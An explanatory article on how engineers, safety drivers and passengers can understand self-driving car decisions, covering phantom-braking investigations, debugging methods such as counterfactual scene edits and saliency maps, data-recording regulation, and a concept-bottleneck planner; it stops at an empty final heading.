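# How Engineers, Safety Drivers and Passengers Understand What a Self-Driving Car Is Doing

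## What it means to understand a self-driving car, and who needs to

A self-driving car has a driving system that does some or all of the driving. The system includes all the hardware and software from the sensors to the steering and brakes. Much of the software is made up of neural networks, which learn from examples and contain no written rules to look up. When the car does something odd, the people in it may have no way to find out why, and researchers in explainable driving are trying to give them one.

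Phantom braking, or braking with no visible hazard, is well documented. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) spent more than four years investigating it in about 695,000 Tesla cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported that their car was travelling at highway speed, with cruise control or a more advanced driving feature on, when it lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. They saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without action against Tesla, but said that this did not mean it had found the cars free of defects. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

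Suppose an engineer, a safety driver (who supervises the driving system and can take over) and a passenger are riding in a self-driving car when it brakes. The engineer wants to know which part of the system caused the braking and what to change to prevent it. The safety driver must decide whether to press the accelerator, take the wheel or do nothing. The passenger wonders whether the braking was normal, and perhaps whether to ride again.

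| | Time available | Access to data | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Hours or more, after the drive | Full logs, which allow a replay of the scene | Can change the software |
| Safety driver | A second or two | The road, the car's movement, a glance at a display | Can brake, accelerate and steer |
| Passenger | The whole ride | The view outside and whatever the display shows | At most a stop button |

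An explanation that suits an engineer can be useless to a passenger. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) expect developers to want fine technical detail and lay users to prefer explanations that need little background knowledge. Timing matters as much as expertise. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) estimate that feedback about a sudden obstacle has to arrive within milliseconds and an account of what the car has detected within seconds, while an analysis of the whole trip can wait for days or even years. They say a takeover, in which a human resumes control, usually lasts a few seconds. They also cite an experiment by Huang and Pitts in which drivers with four seconds' warning reacted faster than drivers with seven, but took over less well. Phantom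 braking is especially hard to explain in time. In the Tesla complaints, the whole event lasted one to three seconds, so many drivers would have pressed the accelerator before an explanation on a screen reached them.

### From the sensors to the brakes

In the conventional design, the driving system is a chain of stages that starts with the sensors. These are cameras, often radar, and in many cars lidar, which measures distance with laser light. (Tesla uses only cameras, according to AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).) Perception software identifies objects, lane markings and signs from the sensor readings, and localisation software works out where the car is. Prediction software estimates where other road users will move. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to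 each point, and control software converts this into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many cars also have automatic emergency braking as a backup, which monitors for an imminent collision and can stop the car whatever the planner has chosen.

Phantom braking could start at nearly any point in this chain. Perception might mistake a shadow for an object. Prediction might wrongly predict that a car in the next lane will cut in. The planner might choose a slow trajectory on a clear road for reasons that are hard to trace in its training. All of these feel the same to the driver. But in the Teslas that NHTSA investigated, emergency braking comes with audible and visual warnings, so braking without them suggests that the cruise-control software is responsible.

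Emergency braking, the car's backup, can also hide a fault. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer, a neural network layer whose units stand for named situations such as "close to cyclist", to a test car from the robotaxi company Motional. On a private track, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it had detected the cyclist, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. But the concept layer's output showed that the planner had not registered the cyclist. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have ended in a collision, and emergency braking had stopped the car when it got too close.

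Developers increasingly replace several stages with one neural network that runs from sensor data to a trajectory, or straight to control commands. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, an engineer can find where an error began in a chain of separate stages, but an early error passes forward and accumulates. With a single network, developers can tune everything towards the end result, which improves performance and saves computation, but they lose the separate components that an engineer would have checked one by one. Some developers use a hybrid design, keeping recognisable modules but training them together with planning as the goal. They also say that the car industry generally sees a trade-off between safety and explainability. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar trade-off, between efficiency and transparency, in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous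 Driving*, and allow that it may not exist.

When the software has separate stages, an engineer can check whether an object was in the list. With a single network, the engineer may have to devise a test, such as editing the scene and running it again. The loss for people in the car is less obvious. The car's screen may show nearby vehicles and pedestrians, but that picture may come from a side branch of the software that has little influence on the trajectory. If so, a clear picture is weak evidence of why the car braked. The same problem may also affect driving models that write a reasoning trace, a text about the scene and the decision, before or alongside the trajectory.

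### Supervised and driverless cars

How a person in the car can use an explanation depends on whether they are supposed to be supervising. The standard scale, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation) and classifies driving features by the role each one leaves to the human. The classification is based on the intended role, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The scale excludes momentary interventions such as automatic emergency braking.

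At Level 2 and below, a human must watch the road the whole time. This applies to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), whose drivers must always keep their eyes on the road and be ready to take over, AP reports. An owner using it does much the same job as a professional safety driver in a test car, usually with less training.

At Levels 4 and 5, the system does not need a human in the car as a fallback. According to an audit notice from NHTSA (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no conventional brake pedal or steering wheel. Everyone who rides in a Cybercab is therefore a passenger. Remote assistants can still give driverless cars some help from outside, and AVSC (2026), an industry consortium, has published guidance on training these assistants.

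Level 3 sits awkwardly in between. The system drives and the human may do something else, but must take over when the system requests it. The joint ISO and SAE edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, illustrates that a Level 3 car may stop in its lane if the human fails to respond, whereas a Level 4 system must reach a condition of minimal risk by itself. Some carmakers are backing away from Level 3. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 feature in this year's revised 7 Series and predicts that Mercedes-Benz will do the same in the S-Class. The reasons include cost and weak demand, and the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards.

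A robotaxi is meant to run without a human driver, but during testing a safety driver sits behind the wheel and needs whatever a supervisor needs.

### The basic terms

Writers on the subject often use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both its output and the causal process behind it. By this definition, a cruise control that slows whenever the gap to the car ahead drops below two seconds is interpretable, but a large neural network that produces the same slowing is not.

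Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation as information in text, speech or pictures that intelligibly gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. "Slowing for the cyclist on the right" is one example. An explanation can meet this definition and still be false, and Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that a system's explanation may not reflect what actually caused its behaviour.

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the car's behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to the listener. If the screen in the Motional car had read "cyclist detected, stopping", the safety driver would probably have believed it, but it would have been false. A faithful explanation can also sound absurd. If perception mistakes a shadow for a stopped car and the planner brakes for it, "stopped car ahead" is faithful even though the lane is empty. Kenny and colleagues found a case of this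 kind, a phantom brake involving traffic cones, in which the explanation was faithful to the planner but wrong about the road. Such an explanation can be very useful to an engineer, but a passenger looking out at an empty lane might reasonably conclude that the car is faulty.

Kuznietsov and colleagues use "justification" to mean a reason why an action was good, which need not describe how the system arrived at that action. For example, "It is sensible to slow down near a school" can be true even if the car slowed because of a shadow.

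A mental model is a person's working idea of how the car decides what to do, which the person uses to predict its behaviour. The safety driver on the Motional track believed that the car detects cyclists and stops for them. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, argue that people look for an explanation when the car's behaviour contradicts their mental model, and gradually stop needing one as the behaviour becomes familiar. They treat surprises about the world separately, since a driver may see a mattress on a motorway and still not know what it means for the car. Their account misses cases like the cyclist tests, where the driver's mental model was wrong but the car did what the driver expected, so nothing prompted the driver to look for an explanation.

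A car's movement can inform people without words. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal early. If a car begins to slow well before a crossing, people can see that it is going to give way, but if it brakes hard in the last few metres, they cannot be sure until it stops.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is. A supervising driver with calibrated trust is a little more at ease on a dry, empty motorway and keeps a foot near the brake in fog. AP reports that NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which Tesla's software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions. Omeiza and colleagues describe how people who trust a system too much use it beyond its limits, while people who trust it too little leave it unused. The stakes are different for a passenger with no controls. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), in *Advancing Explainable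 Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, argue that when people feel they have no control, trust becomes the main factor in how safe they feel, as opposed to how safe they are.

### Understanding one manoeuvre and predicting the next

Someone can know why a self-driving car braked and still not know what it will do at the next junction. Omeiza and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which cover part of the car's behaviour, from global explanations, which cover all of it. They also sort explanations by the question each one answers, such as "Why did you brake?", which concerns a single event, or "What would you do if the cyclist were in the other lane?", which requires a prediction. When they surveyed the field in 2021, global explanations and answers to what-if questions were both rare, although these are the most useful kinds for predicting what the car will do.

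Engineers can use counterfactual tests to get from one event to a more general claim. They change one thing, such as removing an object, and see whether the behaviour changes. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example in which deleting a pedestrian from the scene changed the driving model's output from "stop" to "go", which identified the pedestrian as the reason for the stop. An engineer with recorded drives can repeat this test on many scenes. Safety drivers can't run such tests, so they have to generalise from whatever happened on earlier drives.

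Earlier drives can mislead a driver about how the car works. The Motional driver's idea that the car detected cyclists fitted every stop on the track, but it would have failed the first time emergency braking came too late, perhaps at a higher speed or on a wet road. MIT News points out that a driver who knew the true cause of the stops could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner. A fair test of a mental model therefore has to include situations where a right idea and a wrong one lead to different predictions. Asking people whether they found an explanation clear does not test whether they can predict what the car will do.

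### Two lines of research

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have been asking for decades when operators trust automation and when they should, and they developed the idea of calibrated trust. Research on explainable AI began with a different problem. As Kuznietsov and colleagues recount, early AI programs used explicit symbols and rules, and their conclusions often came with reasoning that a person could follow. Neural networks performed better, but they used millions of learned parameters and did not provide such reasoning, so researchers began to build methods that explain a network's outputs automatically.

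Research on cars has drawn unevenly on both lines of work. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) focused on passengers. Its user experiment found that the need for an explanation depends on the driving scenario and on who the passenger is, and its dataset rates that need for 1,103 video clips. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguished four groups of recipients for explanations, including regulators and car-company executives. The preprint of Tekkesinoglu and colleagues' review, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), counted 135 relevant papers from 2018 to 2023. Only 67 specified whom their explanations were for, and the rest evidently addressed technical users.

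Rakotonirainy and colleagues think research on driver distraction and research on explainable AI still barely connect. In their account, distraction researchers treat inattention as something to detect and warn against, while explainable AI researchers treat an explanation as a property of the system's decision. Neither group has asked whether the explanation should depend on what the driver has already noticed. If a car slows for a pedestrian the driver is watching, an explanation is redundant and adds to the driver's mental load, but the same explanation is critical to safety if the driver has missed the pedestrian.

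## How engineers trace a manoeuvre to its cause

An engineer investigating phantom braking can replay the same few seconds of a drive repeatedly, changing one detail at a time. For example, a test car on an empty motorway in bright sunshine might slow from 65 to 50 mph as it approaches a bridge. The safety driver presses the accelerator to override it and later files a report, and the engineer opens the car's log.

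### From symptom to fix

The engineer first checks which component applied the brakes, since the emergency braking system may have done so, as on Motional's track. Suppose the planner's trajectory slowed the car in this case.

Next, the engineer replays the log, feeding the recorded sensor readings into the same version of the software to see if it brakes again. If it doesn't, the cause may be something the replay leaves out, such as an overloaded computer that delivered a message late. If it does, the engineer works backwards through the stages. In this case, control followed the trajectory correctly. The planner slowed the car because its input included a stationary vehicle in the lane, 70 metres ahead. Perception had reported that vehicle for just under a second. The camera image from that moment shows no vehicle, only the shadow of the bridge.

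The engineer now suspects that perception misclassified the shadow as a vehicle and that the planner braked in response. To test the planner's part, the engineer deletes the vehicle from the object list, changes nothing else and reruns the planner. If the car now keeps its speed, the false vehicle caused the braking. To test perception's part, the engineer lightens the shadow in the recorded image and reruns perception. If the false vehicle still appears, the shadow did not cause the error, and the engineer looks for another cause, perhaps the bridge itself.

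The network has no written rule to correct, so engineers usually collect many recordings of shadowed road, label them as empty and retrain the network. Sometimes ordinary code is at fault, such as a filter that accepts an object after too few frames. Either way, engineers rerun the original scene, other scenes with shadows, and scenes in which a real car has stopped in the shade. The last test matters most, because a network that had learned to ignore dark shapes under bridges would pass the others.

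Eris and Wagner (2025) write in *Revolutionizing Validation and Verification* that test teams often spend hours or even days on log files, unsure whether an error lies in the hardware, the software, the way the parts fit together or the simulator. They give no measurements to support this. They propose a tool that would summarise the cause in a sentence or two, and illustrate it with an invented case in which emergency braking starts 300 milliseconds late because lidar misclassified an object and the software trusted lidar over the camera. The car stops 1 metre from the vehicle ahead instead of 2. But at the scenario's speed of 40 km/h, a car covers about 3.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the delay should have caused a collision unless the car then braked harder than planned. An engineer would still have to correct the lidar's label and rerun the scene before accepting the summary.

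### Reading the planner's costs

Many planners generate candidate trajectories, assign each a cost and choose the one with the lowest. If the log includes those costs, the engineer can see how the candidates compared. In the simplified example below, the progress cost penalises lost time and the collision cost penalises the risk of hitting something.

| Candidate | Progress cost | Collision cost | Total | Total after deleting the false object |
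|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Slow | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Stop | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The car stops because stopping has the lowest total cost. The collision costs must be the cause, because stopping would be the worst choice if only progress counted. When the engineer deletes the falsely detected object, the collision costs disappear and the car continues.

The table also shows that the decision was close, since stopping cost only one point less than slowing. Suppose that the planner multiplies each collision cost by perception's confidence that the object is real, and that the table gives the costs at full confidence. At confidence *c*, continuing costs 9*c*, slowing costs 3 + 4*c* and stopping costs 6. The car will then continue if *c* is below 0.6, slow if it is between 0.6 and 0.75, and stop if it is higher. If perception's confidence in a shadow flickers between 0.5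 and 0.8 from one frame to the next, the planner will keep switching among all three, and the people in the car will feel it brake sharply again and again.

The planner worked correctly on bad information, so the fix should be made in perception. Halving the collision costs would stop the phantom braking, because continuing would then cost 4.5, compared with 5 for slowing and 6 for stopping. But the car would also drive on towards a real object with the same costs.

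The planner assigns costs only to the trajectories it generated. If it never generated a move into the next lane, the table of costs won't reveal the omission. The engineer also needs to understand what each cost represents. If a neural network gives each trajectory a single score, the engineer can see which one scored best and by how much, but not whether a likely collision or some quirk of the training data made the difference. A network that goes straight from camera images to a trajectory may have no costs to read.

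### Saliency and attention maps

With a network like that, engineers often begin with a saliency map, which colours each part of the camera image according to its estimated importance for the output. One way to make such a map is to calculate how much the output, such as the braking command, would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Another is to cover random patches of the image and record how much the output changes each time.

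Attention maps are made from values inside the network. Many driving models use the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. A transformer turns each patch of the camera image into a list of numbers called a token, and each of its layers updates every token by mixing in information from the others. The attention weights determine how much each token contributes. Engineers can overlay these weights on the image so that the patches with the largest weights appear brightest.

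A highlighted patch may not have caused the car's behaviour. Attention weights show how much information one layer mixed in, but later layers may discard it. A saliency map based on tiny changes in brightness can miss a cause. If the network is already braking as hard as it can for a pedestrian, brightening one pixel won't change the braking, so the pedestrian may hardly show up on the map. If engineers cover a patch with a grey square instead, the network may react to the square itself, because it has probably never encountered one in the road. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) add in *What Do They See?* that pixel-level maps are hard to check in dense traffic.

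Even a good map shows where the network responded but not what it responded to. A bright patch around a pedestrian at the kerb could come from the person, the kerb or a crossing sign behind them. In the motorway example, a bright patch over the shadow would give the engineer a good reason to lighten the shadow and rerun the scene, but the rerun would still be needed to test whether the shadow caused the manoeuvre.

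### Causal confusion

Sometimes the map is right but the network has learned the wrong thing. Developers train many planning networks to imitate human drivers in recordings. The recordings show which things occurred together, but the training process has no information about which caused which. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed that networks can therefore pick up false causes, and that giving a network more information can make it perform worse. They found this in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings.

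*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains the classic example, in which a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. When drivers brake for pedestrians, a network trained on images that include the dashboard could learn to brake for the pedestrians or to brake when the light is on.

The light is an easy cue to learn. Suppose the recording has ten frames a second and the light comes on one frame after the human presses the pedal. If the human brakes for three seconds, the rule "brake when the light is on" gives the right answer in 29 of the 30 frames. It is wrong only in the first, when the human reacted to the pedestrian. A network that follows this rule would score well in training but fail to brake for anyone when driving by itself, because the light would never come on. If something else triggered the brakes, the light would come on and the network would keep braking. *Learning Optimal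 and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the road hazard as a hidden common cause of both the human's braking and the light.

To expose this fault, the engineer has to cover the light in the recorded images and run the network again. An ordinary replay hides the fault because the light is still visible, so the network brakes at almost exactly the right times. De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that also relies on interventions. The network either acts in its environment or queries an expert, and the results show which of the possible causes is the real one.

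Developers can easily keep the dashboard out of the camera image, but the car's recent motion reveals much of the same information. A car that has been braking for half a second will usually still be braking a tenth of a second later, and many planners take recent motion as an input. Researchers are still working on the problem. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where humans look to discourage a network from learning false cues. *CofactVLA* (2026) addresses a similar fault in robots that should follow spoken or written instructions. Some habitually grasp the most eye-catching object and ignore the instruction, so the method works out what the robot would do without an instruction and corrects for it.

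### Changing the scene

Covering the dashboard light is a counterfactual test, and engineers can run similar tests on almost anything in a scene. In a driving system with separate stages, the easiest test is to delete an object from the list that the perception stage produces. The deletion is exact and takes seconds, but it tests only the stages after perception.

With a single network, the engineer edits the camera image instead. Inpainting software cuts out the object and fills in what was probably behind it. The edit has to be consistent within each image, from frame to frame and across sensors. If a van disappears from the front camera image but its shadow stays on the road, or if lidar still detects it, the network receives contradictory evidence and may behave oddly for that reason alone.

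Removing an object shows whether it affected the manoeuvre, but not which of its properties did. To find that out, the engineer can make smaller edits, such as turning a red light green or moving a parked car away from the lane a little at a time. If the planner brakes when the parked car is 40 centimetres from the lane but not when it is 60 centimetres away, the engineer has learned something that applies to other parked cars.

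Sometimes another road user's action caused the manoeuvre. Suppose a van in the next lane drifted towards the test car just before the car braked. The engineer rebuilds the scene in a simulator, runs it up to the moment before the drift and then keeps the van in the middle of its lane. If the test car no longer brakes, the drift was the cause.

This test needs a simulator because the recording no longer applies once the test car behaves differently. The recorded images show the road from the car's original position, so the simulator has to generate new ones. It also has to change how other drivers react. If the test car no longer brakes, a driver behind who braked in response should now keep going. The simulator gets these reactions from a model of human driving, and if that model is poor, the test result may be wrong.

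All these methods can miss a cause if a scene contains more than one good reason to stop. When the light is red and a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car will still stop if the engineer only deletes the pedestrian or only turns the light green. An engineer who tried just those two edits could conclude that neither the light nor the pedestrian mattered. Changing both at once avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations grows quickly. On a street with 32 objects, removing each object on its own takes 32 tests, and removing every pair takes another 496.

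Researchers also use object removal to check whether a driving model's written reasons match its behaviour, as in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026).

### Erasing objects from 210 street scenes

Panda and colleagues tested object removal on a large scale with Alpamayo 1, a driving vision-language-action model (VLA) from NVIDIA that takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. They wanted to know which objects affected the trajectory, and whether they could follow an object's influence through the network.

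They took 210 front-camera images from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, choosing the frame with the most objects from each scene. Software detected and outlined between 6 and 32 objects per image. Google's Gemini then erased the objects one at a time and filled each gap with a plausible background, which produced 3,062 edited images.

Alpamayo 1 generates several possible trajectories for each image, and these vary partly by chance. The researchers averaged the trajectories for the original and edited images separately, then measured the distance between the two averages at each point in time. They reported the mean of these distances and the distance at the end of the trajectory. The table gives both for the main types of object.

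| Object erased | Number | Mean shift (metres) | Shift at the end (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 | 1.89 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 | 1.42 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 | 1.40 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 | 1.32 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 | 0.98 |

Some of these results are reassuring. Erasing a traffic light shifted the trajectory more than erasing a typical car or person, even though lights take up little of the image. Erasing a red light shifted it by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, although the software could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Most cars made little difference when erased. A quarter of them shifted the trajectory by about 5 centimetres or less, but one shifted it by 7.8 metres.

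Large objects had more influence, but this result is harder to interpret. A bus blocks the road and hides whatever is behind it, so a planner should respond to it. But erasing a bus also means repainting a large part of the image, which may itself affect the planner. Repainting an equally large patch of empty background would help separate the two effects.

The results for individual objects were much less reliable. The researchers ranked the objects in each scene by their influence and repeated the test with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Only about 40% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there from run to run. A pedestrian who had already crossed sometimes outranked one who was stepping into the car's path, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Erasing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to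 the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole and rarely depends on a single object. Chance may also explain part of it. Running the unedited image through the model many times would show how much the trajectory varies when nothing has changed.

The set-up limits what the study can show about a car on the road. The researchers gave the model a single still image from the front camera and blanked the others. Blank cameras are an unrealistic input, which careful inpainting was supposed to avoid. The researchers also chose the most crowded frames, which left out the nearly empty highways where Tesla drivers complained of phantom braking.

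### Following an object's influence through the network

The researchers used the same pairs of images to compare what happened inside Alpamayo 1. Its vision encoder turns the image into tokens, a 36-layer language model processes them, and a trajectory module produces the path. At each layer, the researchers measured how much the network's internal numbers differed between the original and the edited image.

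In the first 15 layers of the language model, the difference was flat for every type of object. In later layers, erasing a bus made the largest difference, erasing a truck made a smaller one, and erasing a car or bicycle made almost none. The typical difference was tiny at the handover from the language model to the trajectory module, which then greatly amplified it.

The researchers tested whether the internal change went along with a change in driving. They split the edits at the median of two measures, the internal difference at the handover and the change in how well the best trajectory matched the human's. Both measures were above the median in 33% of cases and below it in another 33%. In 17% the internal difference was large but the driving hardly changed, and in the remaining 17% the driving changed although the internal difference was small. The measures therefore agreed in two-thirds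 of cases, compared with the half expected if they were unrelated, so an engineer could not rely on the internal difference to tell whether an object had affected the driving.

Cases where the driving changed without much internal difference are the hardest for an engineer to explain. Panda and colleagues suggest that the object's influence may have bypassed the point where they were measuring, or that the trajectory module may have magnified a difference almost too small to detect. Their comparison does not show which explanation is right, but a technique called activation patching might. The engineer copies the internal numbers at one point from the edited run into the original run and checks whether the trajectory changes to match. If it does, the influence passes through that point.

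Panda and colleagues also tried the logit lens, a tool from language-model research that translates a network's internal numbers into the words they most resemble. Erasing a bus should have made the word "bus" less likely, but it had almost no effect and sometimes made the word more likely. They conclude that the model does not represent objects by name, and that tools made for language models do not carry over to this part of a driving VLA.

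The researchers say their results are reliable for patterns across types of object but not for single objects. This is a problem for debugging, because an engineer investigating a phantom brake needs to know which object, if any, caused it.

### What the car has to record

All of these tests require a record good enough to replay the scene. An engineer needs the sensor readings with exact times, the car's speed and steering, the map, the sensor calibration and the precise version of the software and its networks. For a model like Alpamayo 1, the engineer also needs the random seed, or the replay may produce a different trajectory. An exact replay would reproduce the object list and the planner's costs, but saving them helps the engineer find where an inexact replay began to diverge.

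Regulators ask for less than this, because they mainly want to know who was driving and how the system responded. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes the recorder the United Nations has been designing for automated cars, called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It logs the time of events such as a takeover request, an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a serious fault. Certain events also trigger a more detailed recording. Ordinary crash recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so they may record nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

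The new recorder is part of the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems current state of play* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. The UN Regulation, now number 185, binds countries that apply it, and the European Union and Japan are likely to do so. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt into their own law. Both cover Level 3 and above, so neither would apply to a supervised system like Tesla's.

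Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect within about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

The recorder will probably also store camera images. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an April correction to the draft that made images mandatory from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event. Draft guidance would also require a publicly available standard for the interface investigators use to retrieve the data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

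Fourteen seconds of images would easily cover a phantom brake like the ones Tesla drivers reported, but one that ends without a collision may not trigger the recording. In March 2026 the UN group in charge of the recorder was still trying to clarify what counts as a near miss, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The events and data that Chen and Hynd list also do not include the planner's costs or a network's internal numbers, so investigators would still need the manufacturer's own logs to find out why the planner made the car brake.

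Voluntary standards fill some of the gaps. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) specifies a common format and a minimum set of data to record, partly because the driving system's data may be the only record of a crash. IEEE 7001, from the engineering association IEEE, covers all kinds of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, so that a developer can state how much each group can find out.

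Regulators have also begun to discuss planners that consist of a single network. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan collected views from governments and industry, who broadly agreed that Regulation 185 can apply to such systems without treating them as a special case, and that being able to explain a fault and find its root cause is important. Japan proposes to work out what kind of explanation engineers would need to trace and correct a fault, and then to consider whether the regulation needs to change. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

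## Making the planner decide through named concepts

Some planners reduce each candidate trajectory to a single score, so an engineer can see which one the planner chose but not why. The experimental planner in Motional's test car worked this way. Kenny and colleagues rebuilt its last stage to calculate every score from a set of named situations, such as "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and a screen in the car showed how strongly each one registered. They call this design the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). They posted a preprint in November 2024, and the version *Nature* published on 2 September 2026 reports different studies of how people used the explanations.

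Researchers call a layer like this a concept bottleneck, because everything that affects the network's final output must pass through the named concepts. A network that identifies birds, for example, could first score features such as "red breast" and "hooked beak" and then choose a species from those scores alone. If it gave "red breast" a low score for a bird whose breast was plainly red, a birdwatcher could correct the score and check whether the species changed. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to driving with a network that learned its concept layer and the vehicle's control commands together. CW-Net instead starts from a planner that can already drive and changes only its last stage.

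CW-Net's predecessor, the prototype-wrapper network or PW-Net, also wrapped an existing network but compared the current situation with specific examples called prototypes. CW-Net replaces the examples with general types of situation. Kenny and colleagues say this makes the method more robust and shows which part of the training data is influencing the car at any moment. They acknowledge that CW-Net can attribute a stop to "approaching stopped vehicle" but can't explain why it classified the scene that way. With a prototype, an engineer could at least open the matching example and look for what the two scenes have in common. The researchers suggest that a later system could combine types with prototypes.

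### From one reward to several concepts

The planner works from a description of the scene rather than directly from camera images. Perception software builds this description from sensor readings, and it covers the car, other road users, the map and the route. The table lists the parts that process the description and what the researchers did with each.

| Part | Input | Output | In CW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
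| Scene encoder, H | Scene description, s | Numerical summary of the scene, h | Frozen |
| Trajectory generator, G | Scene description, s | 146 candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τ₁₄₆ | Frozen |
| Scene-trajectory encoder, E | h and one candidate, τᵢ | Numerical summary of that candidate in that scene, zᵢ | Frozen |
| Reward layer, R | zᵢ | Reward, rᵢ | Removed |
| Concept classifier, C | zᵢ | Concept scores, cᵢ | Added and trained |
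| New reward layer, R′ | cᵢ | New reward, r′ᵢ | Added and trained |

The original reward estimates how closely a trajectory resembles what a human driver would do in the same scene. The developers trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works out a reward from examples of good behaviour. At each step, the planner picks the candidate with the highest reward:

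choose the τᵢ with the largest rᵢ, where rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

CW-Net follows the same rule with an extra step in the middle:

choose the τᵢ with the largest r′ᵢ, where r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

Each concept score starts as a raw number, positive or negative, and a standard function converts it into a probability. The softmax function makes the probabilities of all the concepts add up to 100%, so a rise in one lowers the others. The sigmoid function converts each score separately, so several concepts can be likely at once. Kenny and colleagues allow for either or both. Their diagram shows "close to another vehicle" at 72%, "approaching stopped vehicle" at 35% and "close to cyclist" at 12%. These add up to 119%, so they must be separate probabilities.

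### How the new layers learn

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. CW-Net has two losses. The concept loss compares the classifier's scores with labels for the type of scene, which ties each unit of the layer to one name. The imitation loss compares the new reward layer's preferences with the choice the original planner made. It is a cross-entropy loss, which converts the rewards into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the original planner's choice. If *k* is the number of the trajectory the original planner chose, then

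imitation loss = −log( exp(r′ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(r′ⱼ) )

For example, suppose three candidates have new rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the original planner chose the first, that choice has a probability of 67% and the loss is 0.41. If it chose the last, the probability is only 9% and the loss is 2.41, so training will push that candidate's reward up and the others down.

CW-Net is trained to match the original planner's choices rather than the human driver's, so it also learns to repeat the planner's mistakes. Engineers want this because the mistakes are what they need to explain.

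The researchers used a focal loss for the concepts, which concentrates training on the examples the classifier gets wrong. Its usual form multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave the correct answer. With γ set to 2, an example with a *p* of 90% keeps 1% of its weight, and one with a *p* of 10% keeps 81%. This should help with rare situations such as driving close to a cyclist, which a classifier can otherwise get wrong with little effect on its average loss.

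If all 146 candidate trajectories had the same concept scores, the formulas would give them the same reward, the planner could not choose between them, and the imitation loss would stay at about 4.98, the natural logarithm of 146. The planner's choice therefore depends on how the scores differ between candidates, but the screen in the car shows only the scores of the winning trajectory. An engineer who wants to know why the car stopped would also need the scores for the trajectory that kept going, so the car's log would have to include them.

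CW-Net keeps parts of the original deep learning model frozen but has a new final layer, so its explanations apply to the modified planner. MIT News writes that CW-Net produces them without altering the original model, which is true only of the frozen parts. If a fleet is running the original planner and a car brakes for no visible reason, replaying the drive through CW-Net will explain the braking only if CW-Net makes the same choice in that scene.

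### Unchanged driving, unreliable labels

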